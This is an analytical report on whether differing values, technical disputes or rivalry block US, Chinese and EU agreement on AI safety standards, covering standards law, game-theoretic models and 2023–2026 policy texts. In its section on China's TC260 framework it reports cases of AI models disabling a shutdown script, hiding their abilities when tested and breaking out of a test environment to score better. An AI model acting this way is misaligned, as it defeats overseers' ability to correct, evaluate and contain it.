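# Do differences in values or technical disagreements block international agreement on AI safety standards?

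## What an AI safety standard is and what could stop countries agreeing on one

An AI safety standard is an agreed written rule on how to build, test or manage an AI system to prevent it from causing harm. Companies follow some of these rules voluntarily, and the law requires others. The United States, China and the European Union have all published principles for AI that use many of the same words, yet they have few safety standards in common. One explanation is that the three want to protect different things. Another is that experts cannot yet agree on how to tell whether an AI system is safe. A third is that the governments compete and distrust one another so much that neither values nor science makes much difference.

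The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the countries' values conflict, negotiators need rules that people can accept for different reasons. If the problem is measurement, funding research may help more than holding another summit. If the problem is mistrust, each side needs ways to check what the other does.

### Kinds of standard and who writes them

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define a standard as a document that participants settle by consensus, that a recognised body approves, and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Lane (2026) quotes their formal definition in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, the US federal agency for measurement and standards.

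Four kinds of standard matter most for AI safety. A terminology standard defines words, so that engineers in two countries mean the same property when they discuss "robustness". A management process standard sets out how an organisation should run itself, including how to identify risks and who must sign off on them. A test method specifies how to measure something. *Types of standards*, a short guide from the Estonian standards body EVS, includes sampling, statistics and the order of the tests under this heading. A performance threshold sets the result a product must reach. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* groups thresholds with test methods and gives the example of medical devices, where a standard can cover both how to test the device and how accurate it must be to count as safe.

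People disagree about test methods and thresholds for different reasons. Whether a test measures a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is a question of fact, while how much of that ability is too much depends partly on what a society is willing to risk. Process standards tend to be easier to agree on than either, but they settle less, because two companies can follow the same risk procedure and release very different models. AI has had few measurement standards. Lane cites NIST's finding that relatively few projects of the main ISO/IEC committee on AI have dealt with measurement, and that none has dealt with monitoring the effects of AI systems on society after their release.

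Governments do not write most of these documents. Kerry (2024) explains in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, a study for the Brookings Institution, that ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, some public and some independent, and that industry experts usually lead the drafting. Domestic practice varies more. In the United States, private organisations write standards under a nonprofit, the American National Standards Institute, while NIST convenes and advises. In the EU, the European Commission can ask the European standards bodies for a standard to support a particular law. In China, state agencies organise the work and companies do much of the drafting. The main drafting body for generative AI there is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards.

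### How a voluntary standard becomes law

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) law, a document is a "standard" only if compliance is voluntary. If compliance is mandatory, it is a "technical regulation". *The 'Standard' in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* traces this distinction through the negotiations that produced it. A government can turn a standard into a technical regulation by copying it into its rules or by ordering companies to follow it.

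The EU gives standards legal effect less directly. The European Commission sends a request to the standards bodies, whose joint committee on AI drafts the text while Commission officials observe. Under EU law, a standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard. Once the bodies have published it, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*, which gives it legal effect. Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system that meets a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since a public authority that doubts the system must show that it breaks the law. Companies don't have to use the standard, but those that don't give up a good deal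 of legal certainty.

Trade law also encourages common rules. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a member that regulates a product must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard for a recognised purpose, such as health or safety, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. There is a wide exception, however, which lets a member depart from an international standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving its legitimate objectives, including national security. The agreement also applies to products, so an AI model that customers use over the internet may fall outside it.

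### Four levels of agreement

An international agreement can be anything from a shared statement to a system of inspections. The weakest form is a joint declaration, in which governments endorse the same principles but promise nothing that an outsider could check. A common technical text goes further, since the parties accept the same definitions, procedure or test, though each may still decide whether to make it compulsory and how to enforce it.

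Mutual recognition, the next step up, means that a country accepts a product another country has approved without approving it again. The WTO agreement encourages members to consider treating each other's regulations as equivalent even where the wording differs (Article 2.7), and to be willing to negotiate the acceptance of each other's test results (Article 6.3). Either way, a government has to rely on foreign officials and laboratories. This is harder when one country uses type approval, where a public authority approves a product before sale, and the other uses self-certification, where the maker declares that the product complies and the authority checks afterwards.

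The strongest level is a treaty with verification: binding limits, together with ways for each party to check that the others are keeping them.

These levels run roughly from easiest to hardest to agree on. The order isn't strict, since two rivals might sign a narrow treaty and never recognise each other's product approvals. But it helps readers avoid the common mistake of treating agreement at the lowest level as evidence that countries can agree at the highest, or failure at the highest as proof that they can't agree on anything lower.

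### Values, technical disputes and rivalry

A value difference is a disagreement about what to protect or how much it matters. For example, Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) reports that Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU base their approaches to AI on rights and democratic values, while China defines the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. A chatbot that helps users organise a protest could be considered harmless under the first approach and a safety failure under the second.

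A technical disagreement concerns facts, definitions or methods. For example, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, published in 2023, helps organisations set up a management system for AI. The European Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system required by the AI Act, and asked for a new European standard. This example is not purely technical, because a mismatch of goals can reflect a difference in values.

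Rivalry is the concern that a rule will help a competitor or that the competitor will break it, and it can arise even between countries with the same values. Kerry finds that the American and European strategies on standards for AI and other new technologies are partly a reaction to China's larger role in international standards bodies and its efforts to steer them towards Chinese interests. He thinks these worries are exaggerated. People who sit on the committees told him that Chinese participants were often constructive and that attempts to manipulate the process mostly failed.

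It is easier to find one of these differences than to show that it blocked an agreement. Here, a difference counts as having blocked an agreement if the outcome would probably have changed without it. The Commission's objection to ISO/IEC 42001 seems to meet this test, at least on the Commission's own account, because the Commission would have had little reason to ask for another standard if the goals and definitions had matched. China's emphasis on social stability fails the test for at least one outcome. Chatham House points out that China still took part in the first two AI safety summits and held talks with the United States. The same difference might still block something more demanding. Shared values don't guarantee agreement either. Chatham House notes that Western governments disagree with each other over how to define levels of risk and what to require of developers.

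The test has two weaknesses. First, when two obstacles are each enough to prevent a deal, removing only one changes nothing, so the test wrongly suggests that neither blocked agreement. It is fairer to say that they blocked it together. Second, governments do not always give their real reasons. Lane notes that they can use technical standards as trade barriers to protect a market, and an official doing so will probably talk about safety or test methods. What a government accepts in similar cases is usually better evidence of its reasons than its stated objection.

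### When both sides want a common test

Two simple games show how governments with the same values and the same view of the facts can still fail to agree. In the first, governments A and B would both gain from a common safety test for AI models, because their companies would then need to pass only one test. But each government would prefer the common test to be its own, which its companies already know how to pass. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

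| | B adopts A's test | B adopts B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts A's test** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts B's test** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. Once the two governments have settled on a test, neither gains by leaving, because if A abandons B's test, A's payoff drops from 2 to 0. The agreement therefore needs no policing, and the only difficulty is reaching it. Suppose the governments choose without talking, and each randomises its choice so that the other has no reason to favour either test. Each then picks its own test three times in five. They fail to match 52 per cent of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get if both used the other's test.

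A deep enough clash of values would change the payoffs. If B thought A's test so harmful that using it was worse than having no common test, B's payoff in the top left cell would fall below zero, and only B's test would remain as a possible deal. If A felt the same way about B's test, no deal would be possible. A technical dispute can have the same effect when each side believes the other's test does not work.

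Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, argued in 1991 in *Global Communications and National Power* that international communications had mostly posed problems of this type. States agreed on what they wanted to avoid, such as radio stations interfering with each other, but disagreed over which of several workable arrangements to adopt. They were on the Pareto frontier, where no party can do better without another doing worse. Clever institutions cannot resolve that kind of disagreement, and in Krasner's account bargaining power mostly decided the outcome. Sharing out the radio spectrum caused little conflict before the 1970s. Then new technologies changed states' interests and relative power, and states began to fight over who got what.

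Krasner also describes two areas, radio broadcasting and the observation of the earth from space, in which no international regime formed. In both, states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal, so the stronger states did as they pleased. These cases suggest that differences in values could block agreement on AI, but they don't isolate the effect of values, because a strong state that can get its way without an agreement has little reason to compromise on anything.

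### When each side gains by cheating

The second game is about restraint. Suppose A and B both promise to hold back any new frontier model until it has passed safety tests. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Each would prefer to go ahead while the other waits.

| | B keeps the promise | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
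| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoners' Dilemma. If B keeps the promise, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping the promise. A does better by cheating whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 when they could have had 3. Agreeing on the text of the promise doesn't change the incentive to cheat.

Repetition can sustain restraint, provided that cheating is discovered. Suppose the two governments face the same choice every month, and each abandons restraint for good once it catches the other cheating. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's, and *k* the number of months it takes to discover cheating. A cheat gets 4 a month for *k* months and 1 a month after that, while keeping the promise yields a steady 3. Cheating therefore brings no gain when *d* to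 the power *k* is at least one third, and verification helps by making *k* smaller. If discovery takes a month, *d* need only be 0.33. If it takes a year, *d* must be about 0.91, which is a lot of patience to expect from a government that believes it is in a race.

Most real negotiations contain both games. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting issues into one type or the other, because states nearly always have to bargain over the terms first and then enforce them. Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms first, since they will live with those terms for longer. Fearon is also wary of small payoff tables, because most of the argument goes into choosing the numbers and nobody can observe a government's payoffs directly.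 The same concern applies to the two tables above.

### Accepting one rule for different reasons

Even where values do differ, countries may not have to settle the difference to agree on a standard. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for this. The main example in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) is the protection of endangered species. People can support the same law because they think we have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein also describes the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had no prospect of agreeing on whether punishment should follow desert or deterrence. They based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences. In Sunstein's view, the losing side in such a settlement gives up less, because nobody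 has rejected its deeper convictions.

Applied to AI, the idea suggests that Washington and Beijing could adopt the same test of whether a model helps users build biological weapons, even if one cited the right to life and the other social stability. The idea works best for concrete rules. People can also agree on a general principle but disagree about every application of it. Sunstein's example is people who all favour equality but disagree about affirmative action. A joint declaration on "safe AI" may be this looser kind of agreement.

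Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend incompletely theorized agreements to researchers who disagree about whether present or future harms from AI matter more. They also warn that such agreements can be brittle, an objection that applies to governments too. Because the parties never examined their reasons, they do not know where their agreement ends, and a change in the technology can take them past that point without warning. Two governments might share a test for models that help people break into computer networks, until a model appears that is very good at getting round state censorship. One would want to add that skill to the list of dangers, and the other might want to protect it. Judges who reach such a point still have to decide the case, whereas a government can stop using the test.

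## What American, Chinese and European policy documents say

Governments that support the same rule for different reasons still have to agree on its wording, and the language of their domestic policies limits what they can accept internationally. Their policy documents differ in legal force as well as in content. The EU AI Act binds companies, and only the EU's legislature can change it. American policy rests mostly on presidential orders, which direct federal agencies and which the next president can revoke. China has a binding regulation on generative AI, a set of voluntary technical guidelines, and several diplomatic texts addressed to other governments. A diplomatic text commits a government to less than a statute does, so the same words are weaker evidence of what the government would agree to when they appear in a diplomatic text.

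### The United States before and after January 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed in October 2023, set out eight guiding principles, including safety and security, support for workers, privacy, and equity and civil rights. Its main requirement applied to developers of the largest models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to report their training runs and safety test results to the government, but the order gave officials no power to stop a release.

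President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to write a replacement policy. The resulting policy appeared on 23 July 2025. It contains 90 separate federal actions, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*.

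The White House's official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens by giving "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI as the purpose. The full text, which Georgetown University's AGORA archive reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), puts companies in the lead and gives government the job of removing obstacles for them. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. When awarding discretionary AI funding, they were to consider whether a state's own AI laws might make the funding less effective. The administration named innovation, national security, American workers and free speech as interests to protect.

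America's AI Action Plan did support some safety work. It said that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposed research on interpretability, which means finding out why a model produces a given output. It called for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one area it preferred a mandatory rule, under which institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on voluntary statements.

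The administration wanted other countries to adopt American hardware, models and standards as a package, within what the Action Plan calls "America's AI alliance". It complained that too many efforts at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union had favoured burdensome regulation or "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". In the same paragraph of the plan, it accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The American complaints therefore involve both value differences and rivalry. People who sat on standards committees had given Kerry a milder account of what Chinese participants do there.

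### The American documents of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. In it, he still credits American leadership partly to rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", but he also accepts that advanced models create new national security problems, specifically hacking. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

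Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' ability at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to pick those partners. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That slightly understates the 2025 plan, which had already asked CAISI to test frontier models together with their developers. The order adds the review window and the classified benchmark. The secrecy matters for international standards because foreign governments can't adopt a test they aren't allowed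 to read.

Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum on AI in national security. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to use several suppliers. Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can switch off or degrade a system that American forces depend on. Agencies may not use or develop AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

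Readers disagree about what the memorandum emphasises. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, treats the memorandum and the executive order together as a turn from deregulating industry towards security. Parts of the text support each reading. It requires faster purchasing, but it also gives the defence secretary (through the NSA) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems.

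The third American document of that month is aimed at other governments. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published, the signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", joint research on energy and semiconductors, and cross-border investment. They also plan to explore exporting their "AI stack" together. UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Partnership Deepens Through Pax Silica Initiative* reports that 35 countries endorsed the statement at a summit in Washington. Pax Silica is an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for AI. The statement is a weak declaration, made up largely of aspirations. It lists entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law as shared values but omits democracy and human rights, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about those two to sign.

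None of these three documents contains the word "safety", but the administration still wants what engineers usually mean by it. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Controllability, for example, is the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. A European or Chinese engineer could accept that definition without much trouble. The administration's reason for wanting these properties has changed, and is now that the armed forces should be able to rely on their tools.

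### Where American practice departed from the text

Before the June order, some officials had likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Under the final text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, which leaves open whatever other laws allow. This is narrower than the explicit ban described in Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

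Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws, invoking export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) recounts these events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

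Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, acknowledged the policy behind this episode at the Pax Silica summit, saying that fears for infrastructure and cybersecurity had led to a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing top models. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the remark and added that he had not answered its questions about Anthropic. Anyone who read only the executive order would underestimate how much control over releases Washington was willing to exercise. A foreign negotiator should probably give the episode more weight than the clause.

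### China's diplomatic texts

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and within a week China's ambassador had sent it to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). This suggests that Beijing prefers to work through the UN, where every country has a seat and the United States has no veto over most of the technical work.

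The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023) calls for AI to be "people-centred", to respect human rights and interests, and to follow values common to all humanity, among which it lists democracy and freedom. It also calls for governance frameworks and standards with broad consensus. Much of this vocabulary would fit in an EU policy document, but the passages on sovereignty are more distinctive. They say that a company offering AI in another country should obey that country's laws and accept its jurisdiction, and that nobody should use a technical lead in AI to manipulate public opinion abroad or interfere in another state's social system. All countries, the document says, have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, in the English quoted in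 IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

Some agreements could be easier to reach if each state decides what AI may do on its own territory. If Beijing insists only that foreign chatbots in China follow Chinese content rules, it need not object when Europe sets its own conditions. The passage on exclusive groups is harder to reconcile with American policy, because the 2025 Action Plan proposes an alliance that countries join by buying American technology, and controls to keep that technology from adversaries.

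China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the American plan. The version from the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)* (2025), calls AI "an international public good" and says governance should serve the UN's Pact for the Future and its Global Digital Compact, two agreements that UN members adopted in 2024. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), China's planning ministry and other departments issued a cooperation plan in July 2026 with practical measures in eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development. This came less than a month after the Joint Statement from Washington. Both governments were offering other countries help with AI infrastructure, on terms that would tie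 those countries more closely to one supplier.

### China's rules at home

China's most important binding text on AI is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Its stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article forbids discrimination, pornography and false information. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The regulation covers services offered to the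 public in mainland China, so it doesn't apply to a company that builds a model only for its own research.

China covers the technical side in a separate document, an AI safety framework that the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024. The committee released the third version on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework isn't binding, but regulators may follow it when they supervise companies, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

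TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls innovation and development the foremost task. It favours regulatory "sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies can make mistakes without the usual penalties. But it also says authorities should act promptly on risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, or humanity's survival and development. The framework combines government supervision with industry self-discipline and public scrutiny, and gives developers, service providers and users their own responsibilities.

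TC260 sorts risks by where they arise. Some come from flaws in the technology itself, such as false outputs or poisoned training data, and some from how people or organisations apply it, such as software agents exceeding their permissions. Others are wider effects on society, including AI escaping human control. The committee treats loss of control as a serious risk. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, played down their abilities when they detected that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into outside computer systems to get a better score. It also warns that AI which improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control. Safety researchers in California and London use similar language. TC260 wants countries to align their technical standards, and gives a central role to the World AI Cooperation Organization,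 a new body that China has proposed.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

English versions of these documents translate *anquan* (安全) as "safety", but the word also means "security". English speakers usually use "safety" when discussing accidents and unintended harm, and "security" when discussing attackers. Chinese writers can make this distinction by adding other words.

Translators of the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they haven't chosen consistently. The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says countries should "put equal emphasis on development and security", but the ministry's English version of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) lists "safety" first among the qualities AI should have. TC260 puts "Safety" in the English title of its framework, yet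 the lawyer Liza Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, translated the first version's title with "Security". Chinese companies' voluntary commitments also use *anquan*, and their official English title translates it as "security" (Wang 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*).

The ambiguity shows in the risks that TC260's framework lists. *Anquan* risks there include a robot that injures somebody, a model that does not follow its rules despite its training, and a hacker who plants a back door. The same heading also covers supply chains. The committee writes that certain countries, which it does not name, use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips and software. An American official who agreed to work with China on "AI safety" might have the robot and the hacker in mind, but Washington's chip controls would also count as an AI safety risk under the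 Chinese text.

Language differences alone probably do not matter much. The German word *Sicherheit* covers both safety and security, and the German version of the AI Act uses it for product safety and, in compounds, for cybersecurity. Germany still adopted the same law as English-speaking Ireland. Negotiators can deal with an ambiguous word by listing the harms they mean. The entry on export controls would cause trouble even if it were translated perfectly, because the two governments disagree about the controls themselves.

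### The European Union

Article 1 of the EU AI Act lists the law's aims. They are a working single market, wider use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and innovation. The article links this protection to democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits eight practices in the highest category. These include manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour when this leads to unjustified treatment, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few listed purposes, such as looking for a missing person. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

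The next tier down is high-risk systems, which are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Some are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as lifts or medical devices. Others are for uses the law lists as sensitive, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and border control. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records, and design the systems so that a person can oversee them and step in. For most of the listed uses, they assess their own compliance. For a third group of systems, including chatbots and tools that make deepfakes, people must be told that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. Other systems, such as spam filters, have few new obligations.

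The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document how they built their models, with an exemption for some open-source ones. If a model could cause harm on a large scale, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Biden's executive order included a similar reporting duty, with a threshold ten times as high.

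The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which it leaves to the member states. But national security is the main subject of the American documents from 2026 and recurs in the Chinese framework. The Act therefore sets out no common EU position on much of what Washington and Beijing most want to discuss.

Under the AI Act, drafters of standards are asked to take account of international standards that are "consistent with Union values". This is friendlier to international bodies than the American plan, but it lets the EU refuse standards that conflict with those values. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so Europe can spread its rules without a treaty. The EU also works through more than one forum. It joined the American-led Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026 after months of internal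 debate, according to MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains* (2026). A week earlier, leaders at a G7 summit in France had discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, as techpartner.news reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

The EU has also delayed the duties for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did so through a 2026 amending law, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also presented the package as a way to cut costs for European business. Both the late standards and the concern about competitiveness favoured a delay, and it is hard to tell which would have been enough alone. The amendment did not change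 the Act's aims or risk categories.

### The three sets of documents compared

The American column below covers the documents in force since 2025, and the other two cover the texts described above.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated purpose** | Win a race for global dominance in AI; protect networks from AI-enabled attack | Promote innovation while keeping AI safe and under control; share its benefits among countries | A single market for human-centric, trustworthy AI, with a high level of protection |
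| **Interests protected** | National security, innovation, free speech, workers | National security, social stability, the public interest, lawful rights, human survival | Health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy |
| **Role of the state** | Removes rules, buys and tests AI; release controls stricter in practice than on paper | Promotes the industry, assesses public services before launch, controls content | Bans some uses, sets duties for others, enforces with fines |
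| **Legal force** | Mostly presidential orders and voluntary arrangements | Binding rules for public generative AI; voluntary technical framework | Binding law, with the main high-risk duties deferred to December 2027 |
| **Preferred forum** | Alliances led by the United States | The UN and a new world AI organisation | Its own market, plus international standards consistent with EU values |

Some of these contrasts reflect the type of document as much as the policy. Free speech appears in American AI policy partly because the administration was attacking its predecessor. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression, and the AI Act incorporates the Charter by reference. When an interest is missing from a cell, another law may cover it.

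### What each side means by "bias"

All three governments object to biased AI. Each has issued instructions about bias, and comparing them is a good way to see how far the governments agree.

The EU understands bias chiefly as unequal treatment. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Providers may process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, when they cannot find and correct the bias in any other way. The Act has no general definition of bias, and another article uses the word in a different sense when it refers to "automation bias", the tendency of human supervisors to trust a machine too much.

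Chinese officials use "bias" in a similar way, but also in a second way. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the 2023 Initiative warns against bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender. TC260 says bias arises when developers let human preferences influence the choice of features and weights, knowingly or not, or when they train on data that is poor or too uniform. A European regulator would recognise this account. But TC260 also lists "biased" training data next to false data as a threat to the model's values, and warns that it may lead the model to produce illegal content. Whether content is illegal depends on the 2023 regulation, with its core socialist values, so in this second use "unbiased" partly means that the state accepts the model's political outputs.

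The American government's use of the word "bias" changed with the administration. Biden's order treated bias as discrimination that AI might deepen in housing, hiring or justice. NIST's AI risk framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for companies, distinguished bias arising from institutions, data and human thinking. The 2025 Action Plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework. (According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.) Instead of discrimination, the plan addresses "top-down ideological bias", meaning political views that a developer builds into a model. An order on "woke AI", signed the same day, applied this to the language models that federal agencies buy. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company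 xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 of every 100 male applicants and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women. Once its deferred duties apply, European law would require the provider to look for and correct this bias. TC260's framework also describes it as a risk. The American documents from 2025 and 2026 don't address it, though employers in the United States still have to obey the laws against sex discrimination.

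A chatbot might refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Action Plan asks CAISI to examine Chinese models for this kind of alignment with the Communist Party's positions and to publish results. A Chinese provider whose chatbot answered fully would risk breaking the 2023 regulation. Article 10 of the AI Act has little bearing here, because an ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system and refusing to discuss history doesn't discriminate against the person asking.

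Judging by these texts, Europe and China could conceivably agree on a test for discrimination in hiring tools, but the United States and China could not agree on a test for political bias, because a chatbot that met one government's criteria would fail the other's. More research on measurement would not remove this difference in values. The difference has limited reach, however, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen can be written without the word "bias".

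### Lasting differences and recent changes

In 2023, American and European officials would have meant roughly the same thing by "a biased hiring tool". The gap opened in January 2025, after the EU had adopted its law, and a later president could close it. This makes it a poor example of a deep difference between American and European values, although it can still block an agreement while it lasts. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, so a partner that spends three years negotiating a standard with Washington can't be sure that the US government will still want the same thing at the end.

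Other American positions survived the change of president. Both administrations worried about models that help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, gave NIST a central role in measuring AI, and restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. American disputes with China over technology therefore seem likely to last longer than those with the EU over discrimination.

American policy has not moved steadily in one direction. Under Biden, companies had to report to the government but could release their models freely. The June 2026 order made early government access voluntary, yet within two weeks officials had forced a company to take its models off the market. Mondaq's commentary calls the order a "notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might slow innovation, and attributes the change to the capabilities of the newest models.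 If that is right, new facts about the technology changed American policy within a single presidency, without a change in values.

China has added new concerns to its policy documents while keeping the earlier ones. Its ban on politically unacceptable content has been in place since 2023, and language about sovereignty appears throughout its diplomacy. TC260's concerns have widened over the same period. According to Wen in China Daily, the first framework dealt with flaws in AI and its uses, the second added effects on jobs and ethics, and the third turned to agents that act by themselves. The second version also introduced the principle that people must not lose control of AI. China Daily quoted Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calling this a "major leap" and describing the framework's bottom line as national security, social stability and humanity's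 long-term survival.

By September 2026, American and Chinese documents described the same danger. TC260 warned that AI lets unskilled attackers carry out complex intrusions with instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail against them. The same concern had prompted Executive Order 14409 three months earlier. Neither government described it as a problem to solve with the other. American agencies have orders to protect American companies' models from theft by adversaries, and the Action Plan proposes checking the location of advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern". The Chinese framework lists export controls of that kind as a risk.

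## Studies of how far the three sets of principles overlap

Several teams of researchers have sorted large collections of documents into fixed categories to see how much American and Chinese officials agree on besides the danger of hacking. A few prominent texts aren't enough to tell, because readers tend to find the agreement or conflict they expect. The researchers find a good deal of agreement on general aims, but they disagree about why governments with similar aims write such different rules.

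### A comparison of 44 American and Chinese documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of China and the United States. The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

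The researchers went through the documents line by line and marked each passage about a risk from AI or a way of governing it, which gave them 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They adapted their categories from Georgetown's AGORA archive. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries overlapped in each category and resolved any disagreements through discussion.

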